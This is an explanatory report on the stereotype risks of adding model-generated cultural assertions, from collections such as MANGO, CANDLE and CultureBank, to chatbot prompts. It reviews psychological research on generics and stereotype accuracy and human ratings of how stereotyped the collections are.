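# Stereotype risks of putting AI-generated statements about cultures into chatbot prompts

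## How do generated statements about cultures get into a chatbot's prompt?

A cultural assertion is a short statement that a belief, norm or practice holds in a named cultural group, such as "tipping is uncommon in Japan". Researchers have gathered hundreds of thousands of these assertions, first from the web and later by having language models write them. They then add the relevant ones to a chatbot's prompt, hoping that its replies will suit people in different parts of the world. An assertion about a whole nation is a generalisation and may be a stereotype, so the chatbot may apply it to someone it does not fit. The size of that risk depends partly on where the assertions come from and how software selects them.

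### Models, prompts and retrieval

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. The text it receives is its prompt. In a chatbot, the prompt contains the user's latest message and usually also the earlier conversation and a system prompt, a block of instructions and background that the company running the chatbot puts at the start. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the system prompt for the chatbot Claude supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours. Adding a sentence to the prompt can change the reply without changing the model, so this is an inexpensive way to adapt a chatbot.

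Text embeddings are the usual tool for finding the few sentences in a large store that matter for a given conversation. A smaller model converts each sentence into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. For vectors u and v it is u · v / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 when they point the same way and is near 0 when the sentences have little to do with each other.

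Retrieval is the automatic selection of the stored sentences closest in meaning to the current conversation. In retrieval-augmented generation, as described in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025), software uses the prompt to fetch relevant text from a database, adds that text to the prompt, and passes the result to the model. In this report, injection means adding cultural assertions to the prompt in this way.

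In an early demonstration, *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022) presented a staged conversation about dragons and espresso between GPT-3 and a user in China. GPT-3's replies didn't reflect that dragons are viewed favourably in China or that espresso is hard to get there, though the claim about espresso is itself a rather sweeping cultural assertion. Its replies fitted the setting when the prompt included assertions about Far East Asian culture. When the assertions were about European culture instead, GPT-3 described dragons as evil monsters and recommended a strong cup of coffee.

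### How MANGO produces its assertions

Two years later, three of the same researchers had the model write the assertions itself, using a method they call MANGO (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024, *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*). Each assertion is a triple (c; g; s), where s states a belief, norm or common practice of cultural group g concerning concept c. One of their examples is (tipping; Japan; Not a common practice).

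MANGO fills such triples by prompting GPT-3.5 with either a concept or a group, because asking about every pairing of 30,000 concepts and 11,000 groups would take some 330 million questions, many of them senseless. Some prompts name a concept, such as chopsticks, and GPT-3.5 supplies the groups for which it matters. Others name a group, such as Japan, and GPT-3.5 supplies the concepts. The first round started from 19,940 concepts and 286 groups (272 places and 14 religions), all from older collections. Its output mentioned many new groups and concepts, which a second round used as starting points. This increased the number of groups from 286 to more than ten thousand.

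Each prompt opens with five examples, which the software draws at random from ten that people wrote. The examples are contrastive, meaning that each compares two cultural views of one concept, such as rice being a staple in East Asia and a side dish in Europe. GPT-3.5 follows this pattern. For chopsticks, it generated a statement that they are standard utensils in Japan and that Western countries find them exotic. The researchers used contrast because their earlier requests to GPT-3 for plain sentences about clothing in China had produced bland statements, such as that people there wear coats and scarves in winter. Contrastive examples avoid this blandness, but the format is poorly suited to describing what two cultures share, so the collection leans towards differences between groups.

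The software ran every prompt five times at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and a high setting makes the five answers differ. The concept and culture prompts together yielded 581,563 distinct assertions.

Simple filters then cut this to 507,780. They remove assertions that are very short, longer than 25 words, or more than one sentence. They also remove assertions whose group label contains wording such as "some", "certain", "various" or "parts of", because the collection was meant to cover specific groups and a label like "Some parts of Asia" was treated as noise. An awkward side effect is that the filters remove assertions that GPT-3.5 had limited to part of a region but keep those about "Western countries", of which the finished collection has 5,788.

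Many of the remaining assertions repeat each other in different words, but comparing all half a million with one another would take too much computing power. The software therefore first grouped similar concepts (tea, drinking tea) and similar cultures (Japan, Japanese culture), then clustered only the assertions that fell within the same pair of groups. The clustering method starts with each assertion on its own and keeps merging the closest ones until those left are too far apart. It produced 167,396 clusters on about 11,000 cultures. For each cluster, GPT-3.5 wrote one sentence to represent all the members, and the software recorded how often the members had occurred. That frequency measures how often GPT-3.5 repeated itself, not how many people agree.

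The whole run took less than five hours in January 2024 and cost about $112: $71 for writing the assertions and $41 for the summary sentences. Coverage is very uneven, with 9,097 assertions about the United States, 4,597 about Japan, and 73 about Māori culture.

### From the collection to the reply

The tipping triple quoted above went through all of these steps. GPT-3.5 produced it in response to a prompt about Japan, along with the contrast that tipping is common and expected in the American service industry. Other prompts and runs gave near-duplicates under labels such as "leaving tip" and "tipping at restaurants". Clustering grouped these statements, which occurred nine times in total. The most frequent version contains only the claim that tipping is not common. The other three versions, which account for four of the nine occurrences, add that it can seem rude. The summary sentence includes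 both claims, that tipping "is not a common practice in Japan" and that people may consider it rude or impolite, so a detail from fewer than half of the raw statements became part of the standard wording.

The collection was tested on short scenes between people from two countries, which GPT-3.5 invented along with the first lines of their conversation. In one scene, an American called John is paying for dinner in Tokyo with his friend Kenji. The bill is 8,000 yen, John says he will leave 10,000, and the model has to write Kenji's reply. To find relevant assertions, the software replaces the personal names in the scene description with X and Y, so that they don't skew the embedding, and compares the resulting vector with the vectors of all the assertions. It adds the two most similar assertions to the prompt, provided that their cosine similarity is above 0.5. In this case it added the assertion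 about tipping. Without that assertion, GPT-3.5 had Kenji thank John for a very generous tip, but with it the model had Kenji explain that John need not leave a tip in Japan and that 8,000 yen is fine.

Some matches are less apt. In another scene, Carlos, from Argentina, greets a new Korean friend with a pat on the back. The highest-scoring match, with a similarity of 0.5216, was an assertion about how to beckon politely in South Korea. The next, at 0.5201, said that a gentle pat on the shoulder or back is a common Korean sign of encouragement, which is more relevant but still not about greetings. For a Spanish woman's visit to a Bedouin tribe in Jordan, the software retrieved one assertion about Bedouins and one about the hospitality of "desert cultures" in general. Cosine similarity measures only closeness of meaning, not whether an assertion is true or whether the particular people in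 the scene follow the custom. The software also doesn't use the frequency recorded during clustering to choose assertions.

### Explicit assertions and latent knowledge

GPT-3.5 wrote the assertion about tipping, so in some sense it already had the knowledge, yet it let Kenji accept the tip. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often have cultural knowledge but fail to use it, and their human raters generally preferred the replies with injected assertions. The title of a more recent paper, *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), describes much the same problem.

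The MANGO authors also give four reasons against relying on latent knowledge, that is, on whatever a model's parameters hold without anyone having written it down:

- It depends heavily on the quality of the training text, including its biases, and the model may invent things.
- Nobody can see which piece of knowledge the model used in a given reply.
- Developers therefore cannot control it.
- End users cannot interpret it.

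A stored list of sentences addresses the last three problems well, because a developer can read the list, delete an entry, and record which assertions went into which prompt. It helps much less with the first, because a model that learned from biased text wrote the assertions too. The MANGO paper also acknowledges that nobody can trace a generated assertion to a source, and that OpenAI has not documented GPT-3.5's training data. In the 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues had called collections from language models "inherently problematic" for this reason.

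### Other ways of building a collection

CANDLE, the collection from the 2022 paper, keeps the connection to sources by extracting sentences from C4, a cleaned web crawl of 365 million English pages. The software looks for sentences that mention one of 386 groups, here meaning places, religions and occupations. Hand-written rules then keep general statements, such as "Germans like their currywurst", and discard personal episodes, such as someone's trip to Germany to eat one. The general statements are called generics, which are generalisations that have no quantity word and tolerate exceptions. A language model sorts the generics by topic, and the software then clusters and summarises them much as MANGO does and ranks the clusters by a final score. For food in 196 countries, this process reduced 300 million candidate sentences to 13 million generics and then to 8,800 clusters.

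Distinctiveness makes up one quarter of CANDLE's score and is high when few other groups have a similar assertion. It was meant to remove remarks like "Chinese food is good". Like MANGO's contrastive examples, it favours statements that set a group apart from others.

For *StereoKG*, Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) searched Reddit and Twitter for questions and statements that fit fixed patterns, such as questions beginning with "Why are" or "Why don't" followed by the name of a group. They covered five nationalities and five religious groups (counting atheists as one). Software converted the questions into statements, clustered them and reduced them to triples of subject, predicate and object, which left 4,722 entries. Someone who asks why Germans are so disciplined assumes that they are, and the software turns that assumption into an entry. Deshpande and colleagues wanted to collect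 stereotypes as well as customs, and found the boundary between the two so unclear that they use "cultural knowledge" and "stereotypes" interchangeably.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) also used social media to build *CultureBank*. They objected that earlier collections state cultural knowledge too assertively and hide disagreement within a group. They collected English comments on TikTok posts with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock", and later applied the same procedure to Reddit. A language model extracts from each comment who does what, to whom and in which setting. The software then groups similar comments into clusters and discards clusters with fewer than five comments. For each remaining cluster, it calculates an agreement level, the share of comments that agree with the described practice. A value of 0.6 in a cluster of five means three comments for and two against.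 Automatic and manual moderation then removes offensive material. An agreement level is more informative than MANGO's frequency because it comes from people, but people who comment under a hashtag about culture shock may as easily be visitors as members of the culture.

The newest of the large collections is again generated by a language model. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize MANGO and similar collections for presenting culture as isolated facts, when many customs are sequences. An Indonesian wedding, for example, follows a series of steps that begins with the proposal. Their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph consists of if-then links between two actions. Five kinds of link cover what the person acting needs to do beforehand, what that person or others will want to do next, and how the action affects that person or others. One link might be that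 if people buy groceries, they will want to cook. GPT-4o first writes such links for 65 everyday subtopics in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. Over three more rounds, it adds intermediate and later steps, which join the links into chains. Retrieval works as it does for MANGO, except that the software can add either five single assertions or one chain to the prompt.

| Collection | Built by | Raw material | Form of an entry | Size |
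|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDLE | Nguyen and colleagues, 2022 | Web pages | Sentence, with a summary for each cluster | 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters |
| StereoKG | Deshpande and colleagues, 2022 | Questions and posts on Reddit and Twitter | Subject, predicate, object | 4,722 entries on 10 groups |
| CultureBank | Shi and colleagues, 2024 | TikTok and Reddit comments | Structured description with an agreement level | About 23,000 descriptions |
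| MANGO | Nguyen and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | Concept, group, statement | 167,396 summary sentences |
| Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph | Tonga and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o | If-then links and chains | 37,363 links in English, 16,709 in local languages |

Web-based and generated collections are less distinct than they appear in the table. CANDLE and CultureBank both use language models to summarise their clusters, so the final wording comes from a model even where people supplied the content. Researchers also combine collections. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues built a retrieval database from CultureBank and three other sources, including SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes.

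Work from the second half of 2026 makes the selection more flexible. *CultureConverse* (2026) restricts retrieval to the region in question before it adds cultural context to a prompt. In *CulSTAR* (2026), the chatbot decides at each turn whether to look up norms, and it can query a separate store of taboos. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no store. Instead, it trains a small model to write the norms that apply to each request, using 1,290 examples derived from 610 norms across 124 countries and regions. A second, unchanged model receives these norms with the request and writes the reply. Developers can still read what went into a particular prompt, but they lose one advantage of explicit assertions, which is a finished list they can check before the system goes into use.

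### Deployed products

Judging by what companies have made public, only researchers seem to add stored statements about cultures to chatbot prompts. Nguyen and colleagues and Tonga and colleagues both advise against using their collections in production systems without carefully weighing the benefits and risks.

Companies sell cultural adaptation. Amazon's assistant Alexa+ runs on language models from Amazon and Anthropic, and when it launched in Britain in March 2026, Amazon promised that it would feel "genuinely British" (MacRumors, 2026). For France, Amazon advertises that Alexa+ knows ice cubes in wine are taboo, except in a big glass of rosé on a hot summer day. This is effectively a cultural assertion with an exception, but Amazon does not explain where the assistant gets this information. TechCrunch's *Amazon brings Alexa+ to the UK* lists reinforcement learning (training by reward),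 speech representations that are neutral between accents, and regional embeddings as the methods used for the British version. None of these methods involves adding sentences to a prompt.

OpenAI's public plans look similar. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. The company's rules allow such localisation to change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* reports that OpenAI is fine-tuning a custom ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, which means training the model further rather than adding to its prompt.

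Prompts in deployed systems do include two things similar to generated statements about cultures. One is a cultural cue, anything in the prompt that points to a culture without stating a norm. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that the company's web search tool adds a line with the user's estimated country, and that the model draws conclusions from it. The other is text from web searches. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested a commercial Google service that turns a prompt into a search query and adds relevant passages from the resulting web pages to the prompt. If the question is about table manners in Mexico, these passages can include generalisations about Mexicans, drawn from the open web rather than a curated collection.

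Outsiders cannot rule out that some company goes further. Anthropic publishes one version of Claude's core system prompt, which applies to some chats without web search, but other chats use different prompts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits OpenAI to more transparency when it adapts a model's behaviour "in significant ways", including through system messages, but OpenAI decides which changes are significant.

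## When is a generalisation about a culture a stereotype?

Most entries in these collections are generics, which are generalisations without a word like "all", "most" or "some". "Japanese people don't tip" can be advice to a traveller or a jibe about stingy customers, with no change in grammar. The two uses differ in the claim a reader takes from the sentence and in what the reader then does with it.

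### Four claims in one sentence

A sentence like this one can carry at least four claims, and different facts would refute each of them.

| Claim about | What "Japanese people don't tip" then means | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Few people in Japan leave tips | Restaurant bills on which many do |
| Expectation | People in Japan consider tipping out of place | Diners and waiters who see nothing odd in it |
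| Distinctiveness | Tipping is rarer in Japan than elsewhere | Many other countries where it is just as rare |
| Nature | Something about being Japanese makes people averse to tipping | Japanese emigrants who tip as readily as their new neighbours |

Often, one of these claims is true and another is false. People endorse "boys don't cry", an example from *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022), even though most boys do cry. They accept it as an expectation of boys. Most Canadians are right-handed, yet people reject "Canadians are right-handed", presumably because the trait neither distinguishes Canadians from other people nor has anything to do with being Canadian. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true, though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it.

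Only the claim about nature involves essentialism, the belief that members of a group share a deep, fixed nature that explains how they behave. A stereotype here means a belief that ascribes a trait to people because of their group, applied without regard to the individual. A true sentence about a custom can therefore become a stereotype when a chatbot treats it as a fact about the person it is talking to. This means a reader cannot fully determine from a list of assertions which ones are stereotypes, although some lend themselves to that use much more than others.

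Some psychologists use "stereotype" more broadly. Lee Jussim, a prominent defender of the accuracy of stereotypes, uses it to mean people's beliefs about groups, and Bian and Cimpian (2017) take this usage as their starting point in *Are stereotypes accurate?* Under this definition, every assertion about a culture expresses a stereotype, and the only remaining question is how accurate it is.

### Why exceptions do not refute a generic

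*Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025) points out that one boy who ignores toy trucks disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not the generic "boys play with trucks". According to *Generalizing About Striking Properties* (Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall, 2019), the share of exceptions that people tolerate in a generic ranges from none for "ants are insects" to around half for "ducks lay eggs" and up to 99% for "sharks attack people". In an earlier experiment cited in that paper, participants accepted 77% of generics like the one about sharks.

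This makes a generic about people hard to argue with. Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024), in *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*, note that a speaker can answer an objection by falling back on a weaker reading ("I didn't mean all of them"). By the same logic, a Japanese user who always tips doesn't count as evidence against the stored assertion about Japan.

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie explains this tolerance by arguing that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, rather than claims about quantities. This default picks out what is characteristic, distinctive or striking about a kind, and takes less effort than counting. Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues (2007) found support for this in *Do ducks lay eggs?*. Their participants overwhelmingly judged "ducks lay eggs" true, and many also accepted "all ducks lay eggs", despite knowing that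 most ducks do not lay any. A plausible explanation is that they were thinking of the generic when they answered.

Striking generics ascribe something dangerous or appalling to a group, and Leslie argues that people accept them on the basis of very few cases. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) gives the evolutionary reasoning that failing to avoid a harmful animal may be far worse than avoiding a harmless one. The idea is troubling when applied to people, because a handful of crimes would then be enough for someone to accept a generic about a whole nationality.

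The evidence that danger has a special effect is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Early experiments on invented animals found such an effect. Cella and colleagues found none for animals or for groups of people, and suspect that danger has an effect only when the trait is also distinctive. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found an effect in three experiments but think that earlier work may have overestimated its size.

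Tessler and Goodman, in *The Language of Generalization* (2019), keep quantity at the centre and make the threshold flexible instead. Let p be the share of a group that has some feature. "Some" requires p > 0 and "most" requires p > 0.5. A generic, they propose, requires p > θ, where the sentence leaves the threshold θ open. A listener treats all thresholds between 0 and 1 as equally likely and combines them with P(p), a prior belief about how common such features tend to be:

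L(p, θ | generic) ∝ [p > θ] · P(θ) · P(p)

The bracket equals 1 when p exceeds θ and 0 otherwise. Since a prevalence of p exceeds a fraction p of the possible thresholds, summing over θ gives p · P(p). Hearing a generic therefore multiplies the listener's belief in each prevalence by that prevalence, which shifts belief toward higher values. For a listener with no prior knowledge, the expected prevalence rises from one half to two thirds.

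The speaker in this model says the generic if it would bring the listener closer to the truth than silence would. Under the formula above, it does so whenever p is higher than the average the listener expected. Half of all robins lay eggs, which is above the average for animals because many species lay none. Half of all robins are also female, but so are half the members of most other species, so the listener learns nothing from "robins are female". The share of mosquitoes with malaria is tiny but still far above the share in other animals.

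The same should apply to customs. Suppose listeners expect 1% of any country's people to eat a certain unusual dish, and in one country 10% do, ten times the expected figure. If 60% follow another custom where listeners expected 50%, that is only 1.2 times the expected figure. The model therefore predicts that speakers will generalise more readily about the dish than about the other custom, even though the other custom is far more common. Collections that reward distinctiveness, as CANDLE does, also tend to favour customs like the dish.

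### Weak evidence, strong conclusions

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) compared how common a trait must be for people to accept a generic with how common people assume the trait is after reading one. Participants read about invented animals. Some read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Others learned that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of lorches had purple feathers and judged whether the sentence was true. The average estimate was about 95%, but the average prevalence at which participants called the sentence true was about 70%. For sentences with "most", the two figures were nearly the same.

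If this holds for people, one person can use a generic based on a modest majority, and the next can take it to cover nearly everyone. Cella and colleagues tested this in four studies with 665 American adults and preregistered hypotheses. They replicated the gap for animals, then found one about as large for invented peoples living on an Alaska-sized island with a varied geography. In a separate test without generics, participants expected people to vary more than animals, but that expectation did not lower their estimates once they read a generic.

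Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal (2023), in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, object to how the experimenters calculated acceptance. The experimenters averaged all the percentages at which a participant answered "true", so someone who accepts a generic at 50, 70 and 90% gets a score of 70, although 50% was enough. Averaging also hides any gap for "most", which is true just above one half but scores 80 if a participant accepts it at 70 and 90%.

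Reuter and colleagues therefore asked some participants for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true, and others for the percentage they would infer from it. In their first study, with 114 people, the inferred figure was about ten points higher than the minimum for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". For plain generics, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. In a second study, with 104 people and dangerous features such as "deadly red feathers", the gap was significant for every kind of sentence.

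So the inflation does not seem specific to generics, at least for animals, the only subject Reuter and colleagues tested. But participants did give higher percentages for generics than for "most" on both questions. Replacing a generic with "most" would probably lower the percentage readers infer without stopping them from inferring more than the statement supports.

### Do generics make differences look innate?

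Believing that members of a group share a nature is different from believing that a trait is common among them. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012) studied the first kind of belief with an invented group called Zarpies, whose members differed in race, ethnicity, age and sex so that nothing visible united them. Four-year-olds and adults who learned about Zarpies through generics developed essentialist beliefs about them. In a third study, the researchers led parents to hold such beliefs, and those parents then used more generics when they discussed Zarpies with their children. Generic language could therefore pass essentialism from one generation to the next.

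Later experiments suggest that generics do not always lead people to essentialise a group. Hoicka, Saul and colleagues (2021), in *Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but Not Essentializing*, again used invented social groups and found that both kinds of language led people to generalise about the groups but not to essentialise them. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, used generics to teach 240 American children about a new group, describing biological properties to some children and cultural properties to others. All the children thought the properties were more than accidental. The four- and five-year-olds attributed them to upbringing, while the older children attributed them to essence or upbringing depending on whether they were biological or cultural.

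Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues (2025) describe the belief in a special link between generics and stereotyping as an influential research programme that critics have recently challenged. The critics have the better case about cultural assertions, because most of these are about food, manners and ceremonies, which readers can easily explain by upbringing. Generics about customs can still be harmful, because someone who believes that upbringing has made all Koreans alike disregards the individual Korean just as much as someone who believes that Koreans are born alike.

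### How language models handle generics

The first reader of an injected assertion is a language model, and its reading may differ from a person's. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, compared twelve models with people, using ratings from an earlier psychological study. That study had found that people weigh prevalence (P, from 0 to 100) against cue validity (C, from −3 to +3), which is how strongly a feature points to the kind in question. For sentences that ascribe a feature to a kind, acceptability on a scale from −3 to +3 came out at roughly

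A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A feature found in only 10% of a kind thus gets about +0.7 if it points strongly to that kind (C = 2), and about −2.5 if it points slightly away from it (C = −1). The models followed this pattern less clearly than people did. They also favoured characteristic features, and most of the larger ones rejected "Canadians are right-handed". They identified striking features but gave them no extra weight. Their responses depended most on whether they classed the statement as factually true.

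That is mildly reassuring, but Abassy and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to generics about social groups. They also review several studies which found that models turn generics into universal claims, as people do with generics about ducks. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated generics from scientific writing as more generalisable and more credible than human readers did. If models treat cultural assertions similarly, they would interpret a sentence that a human reviewer approved as a loose generalisation as a firmer claim.

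Many generics should not be read as strong claims about a group. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of generics from web pages and Reddit. The researchers added "all", "most" or "some" to each sentence and checked which word made the rest easiest for a language model to predict. "All" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of the sentences, and "some" for about 20%. These figures reflect the wording a model predicts people will use, so they are only indirect evidence about the groups the sentences describe.

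Social media may add its own bias. Peters and Ojea Quintana studied 1.1 million tweets about political, gender and ethnic groups and found fewer generics than the literature had led them to expect, with none in 78% of the tweets. But tweets with generics received more likes and retweets. StereoKG and CultureBank are built from social media posts, so they start with material in which sweeping statements have been shared more widely than careful ones.

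### A true difference that misdescribes four in ten

Suppose that 60% of people in country A take their shoes off when they visit someone, compared with 40% in country B. A large survey would easily detect this difference. But the statements "people in A take their shoes off" and "people in B keep their shoes on" would each be wrong about 40% of the people they describe.

Comparing random pairs, with one person from each country, shows the overlap. In 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6), only the visitor from A takes off their shoes. In 16% (0.4 × 0.4), only the visitor from B does. In the remaining 48%, they behave alike. A listener who reacted to the generic as Cimpian's participants did, and estimated that 95% of people from A take off their shoes, would expect one exception in every twenty people, but there are eight.

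Measures of how apt a generic is can fail to reflect this. *Generics and Alternatives* (2020) proposes scoring a generic by the prevalence of the feature in the group minus its prevalence in the alternatives. The shoe custom scores 0.2. A custom that 95% of people follow in A and 90% follow in B scores only 0.05, though it is a much better guide than the shoe custom to what a particular person from A will do.

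The figures are useful when a host knows nothing about a guest except that she is from A. The host should then guess that she will take her shoes off, and will be right six times out of ten. But evidence about the guest herself should soon outweigh her nationality. If she makes a remark that is four times as common among people who keep their shoes on, the odds that she will take them off fall, by Bayes' rule, from 60:40 to 60:160, a probability of 27%. For a guest from B who made the same remark, the probability would be 14%. If she says which she prefers, her nationality is no longer relevant. A host who still relies on it is stereotyping her, even though the statistic is accurate.

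### Are stereotypes accurate?

Jussim has argued for years that social psychologists exaggerate the inaccuracy of stereotypes. In the 2015 review *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, he and two colleagues call stereotype accuracy "one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology". If they are right, a collection of popular beliefs about cultures might be a reasonable source of information.

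National character is the hard case for this view. Terracciano and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people in 49 cultures to describe the typical member of their own culture. They compared the answers with the average personality of people in each culture, as measured by self-reports and observers' ratings. People within a culture largely agreed with one another, but their descriptions did not match the measured traits. Terracciano and colleagues concluded that beliefs about national character are unfounded stereotypes.

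Using people's ratings of themselves or their friends to test popular descriptions of a nation is open to question. People who rate their own punctuality, or a friend's, probably compare it with that of the people around them, so a very punctual nation might rate itself as average. This could explain some of the mismatch between the ratings and the popular descriptions. It means the descriptions might be right, but it isn't evidence that they are. Jussim (2018) himself says the field has neglected the question of why some stereotypes are more accurate than others.

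"Accurate" can also mean either that estimates correctly reflect the differences between customs or that the estimates themselves are correct. Suppose three customs are followed by 60, 50 and 40% of a country's people, and an observer believes the figures are 95, 85 and 75%. The observer's beliefs correlate perfectly with the facts because their order and spacing are right, but every estimate is 35 points too high. A chatbot that relied on these estimates could list the customs in the right order but would greatly overstate how many people follow each one.

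Bian and Cimpian object to Jussim's position on different grounds. Beliefs about groups can be statistical ("about 60% do this") or generic ("they do this"), and they argue that neither kind supports his case much. Generic beliefs are unlikely to be accurate because people accept them so easily, while statistical beliefs may have less influence on how people judge one another. A reply on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects in All of Social Psychology*, fairly objects that mistakes about ducks and mosquitoes are not direct evidence about beliefs about people. The distinction still matters for cultural assertions, because the collections consist almost entirely of generics, and nobody can score a generic for accuracy without first deciding what percentage it stands for.

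### Three assertions

The first example, from MANGO, is the assertion that tipping is not common in Japan and may seem rude. Researchers could check how common tipping is and how it is received by looking at bills and asking waiters. The assertion describes a situation rather than a kind of person. Jussim would call it a stereotype, probably an accurate one. On the narrower definition, it is information rather than a stereotype, though a chatbot can misuse it, for example by assuming that a Japanese user in New York objects to tipping.

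"Bedouins are hospitable" is more ambiguous. It can be read as an expectation that Bedouin hosts receive guests, which can be true of the custom even if some hosts fall short, or as a claim that Bedouins are warm-hearted by nature. Although the second reading is flattering, it still assigns a character chosen by other people to a Bedouin who would rather be left alone. Stating the duty and the occasion on which it applies would keep most of the useful content without judging anyone's character.

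The sentence "Velians are deceitful", about an invented people, mentions no custom or occasion. It can hardly describe a social expectation, since few societies ask their members to deceive, and because it is a generic, an honest Velian does not refute it. It ascribes a bad trait to people because they are Velian, and a chatbot could do little with it except distrust a Velian it knows nothing about. Even a survey that found 60% of Velians deceitful, against 40% of their neighbours, would not justify the sentence. Like the sentence about shoes, it would be wrong about four people in ten, but a guest loses nothing when a host wrongly expects them to go barefoot, while an honest Velian may lose a job by being presumed deceitful.

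## How stereotyped are the statements that models generate about cultures?

The makers of two generated collections asked people to mark the stereotypes in samples of the assertions. Both checks have wide margins of error. Studies of stories that models write freely cover far more text, but stories are less direct evidence of what a model asserts about a culture.

### Crowdworkers' ratings of MANGO

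Nguyen and colleagues drew 300 random assertions from MANGO and 300 from each of three older collections. One of these was Quasimodo, a general store of everyday knowledge mined from search queries and question-and-answer forums. They used only the Quasimodo entries that mention places or religions. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, scored each assertion for stereotype avoidance. They gave it a 2 if it avoided reinforcing stereotypes and presenting offensive material, a 0 if it didn't, and a 1 if the case was ambiguous.

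| Collection | Source of the content | Average score | Ratings below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoKG | Reddit and Twitter | 0.85 | 58–100% |
| Quasimodo | Search queries and forums | 1.22 | 39–78% |
| CANDLE | Web pages | 1.54 | 23–46% |
| MANGO | GPT-3.5 | 1.61 | 20–39% |

The last column is calculated from the averages. MANGO's average score is 0.39 below the maximum of 2. If raters who had doubts always gave a 0, about 20% of the ratings would have to be 0s to produce that average, and if they always gave a 1, 39% would have to be 1s. Applied to the whole collection, even the lower figure means that a typical rater would have doubts about some 33,000 of its sentences.

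StereoKG's low score is expected because its makers set out to collect stereotypes. MANGO's lead over CANDLE is small but statistically significant. MANGO may lead because companies try to remove spam and offensive content from their models' training text, which Nguyen and colleagues consider an advantage over the raw web. But the scale combines stereotyping with offensiveness, so polite stereotypes can raise a collection's score. A hurried rater could easily give a 2 to MANGO's sentence that Bedouins are known for their hospitality.

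The raters probably were in a hurry. Nguyen and colleagues estimated 90 seconds for a task of five assertions, which leaves 18 seconds to judge each one on three scales (the other two were cultural relevance and language). The raters also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. For stereotype avoidance it was 0.29, so the raters disagreed 71% as much as they would have by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667. Lopsided ratings may explain part of the low figure, because when most ratings are 2, a few dissenting ones reduce alpha sharply.

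Random disagreement among raters affects the ranking of the collections less than the verdict on any one assertion, because each collection's average is based on 900 ratings. Averaging does not remove errors that the raters share. Nguyen and colleagues note that most Mechanical Turk workers come from the United States or India. The 33 people who took part may not match that pattern, but they cannot include members of more than a few of MANGO's 11,000 cultures. The raters said they were very familiar with the culture 42% of the time and unfamiliar with it 21% of the time. The instructions told them to look up unfamiliar cultures online.

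Outsiders can miss a stereotype because they believe it or because they have never heard of it. For example, someone who has always heard that a certain people are hot-tempered may read the claim as fact and approve it. *JUBAKU* (2026), a bias test with dialogues written by native Japanese annotators, covers topics that Western tests may overlook, such as regional dialects and relationships of rank. Nine Japanese models picked the unbiased reply only 23% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, though they did better on three tests adapted from English. The annotators wrote the dialogues to provoke bias, so 23% is not a typical rate, but the gap between the tests suggests that a model can look fair by foreign standards but not by local ones.

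### Native speakers' checks of the knowledge graph

For their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph, Tonga and colleagues asked native speakers instead. Two of them read 30 assertions about weddings and death for each combination of country and language, looking for overly generalised, stereotypical or unfair assumptions about individuals, including those based on gender roles, religion, region or class. The table compares their answers with those from a separate evaluation, in which native speakers judged whether assertions were specific to the country.

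| Country | Flagged, in English | Flagged, in the local language | Culturally specific, in English | Culturally specific, in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8.3% | 20.0% | 72.7% | 55.9% |
| Indonesia | 1.7% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| Egypt | 0% | 3.3% | 56.9% | 13.4% |
| China | 0% | 0% | 80.8% | 59.1% |

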